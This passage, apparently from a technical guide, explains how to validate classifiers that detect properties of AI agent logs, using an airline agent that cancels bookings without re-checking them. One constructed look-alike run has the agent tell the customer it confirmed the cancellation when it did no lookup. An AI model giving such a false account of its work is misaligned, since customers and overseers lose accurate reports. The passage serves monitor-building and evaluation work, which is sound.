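The builder should first match the two classes on surface features, so that both have the same tasks, agents and log formats, and runs of similar length. Matching is safer than subtracting a feature's effect afterwards, because if the feature always coincides with the label, subtracting it also removes the distinction of interest. If the builder makes examples by editing logs, both classes need the same kinds of edit. Otherwise a head can detect the editing, as the four-number baseline did in the banner study.

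Next, the builder trains a baseline of the same type as the head on metadata alone, such as length, number of tool calls and time of day. If the baseline scores as well as the head does on the embedding, the head's score is no evidence that it uses anything beyond that metadata.

The builder then holds out whole tasks and whole formats, because splitting by step or by run can put data from the same task in both the training and test sets. A head that works on new runs of familiar tasks but fails on new tasks may have learned to recognise the tasks. The right cut-off may also have shifted, so the builder should compare AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, as well as F1.

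Finally, the builder compares positives with look-alike negatives, which share the positives' surface features but lack the property the head should detect. Look-alikes need their own score because failing on them may barely lower the overall AUROC. Suppose they make up 5 percent of the negatives, and the head separates positives perfectly from the other negatives but performs at chance on the look-alikes. Its overall AUROC is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

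### The skipped check

Sharma and colleagues describe an airline run in which the agent cancels two reservations without looking them up again. To apply these tests here, suppose a head fitted to a dozen labelled runs separates runs where the agent makes this check from runs where it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.95.

The step-count baseline may score just as high, because the checking runs contain two more tool calls. To match the lengths, the builder can look for skipping runs in which the agent made two other calls, perhaps to read the fare rules. If the head and the step-count baseline both fall to 0.5 on the matched runs, the head was probably measuring length.

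For the third test, the builder fits the head to cancellations and tests it on seat changes, where an agent should also confirm the result. To hold out a format, the builder could test the head on logs from an airline whose lookup tool has a different name, or on conversations with a different simulated customer.

The look-alikes take more thought, because each should defeat a particular shortcut. Here are four for the same request.

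| Test run | Did the agent check? | Shortcut that gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up both reservations, then cancels them | No | Counting lookups or steps |
| Cancels both, then looks up two other reservations | No | Noting that lookups follow cancellations |
| Cancels both and tells the customer it has confirmed this, without a lookup | No | Trusting the closing message |
| Cancels both, then opens the customer's full list of bookings | Yes | Requiring one lookup per reservation |

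An expert should label these runs too, since people may disagree about whether opening the list is enough. If the head fails on one kind of look-alike, the builder can add a few examples of that kind to the labelled runs and fit the head again. If it then succeeds on new examples of that kind, the embedding contained the distinction, but the head could fit the original labels without using it. If it fails again, the distinction might be missing from the embedding or too faint to learn from so few labels. A head that reads an average of separately embedded actions has almost no chance of recognising the first look-alike, because averaging loses the order of the actions.

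These tests also need labels. With ten checking runs and ten look-alikes, a head that cannot tell them apart will have an AUROC between 0.24 and 0.76 in 95 percent of samples. With 50 of each, the range is 0.39 to 0.61. Repeating a few templates many times doesn't narrow the range much, because runs from one template tend to succeed or fail together. A builder with 24 expert labels may therefore need more labels to test the head than to fit it.
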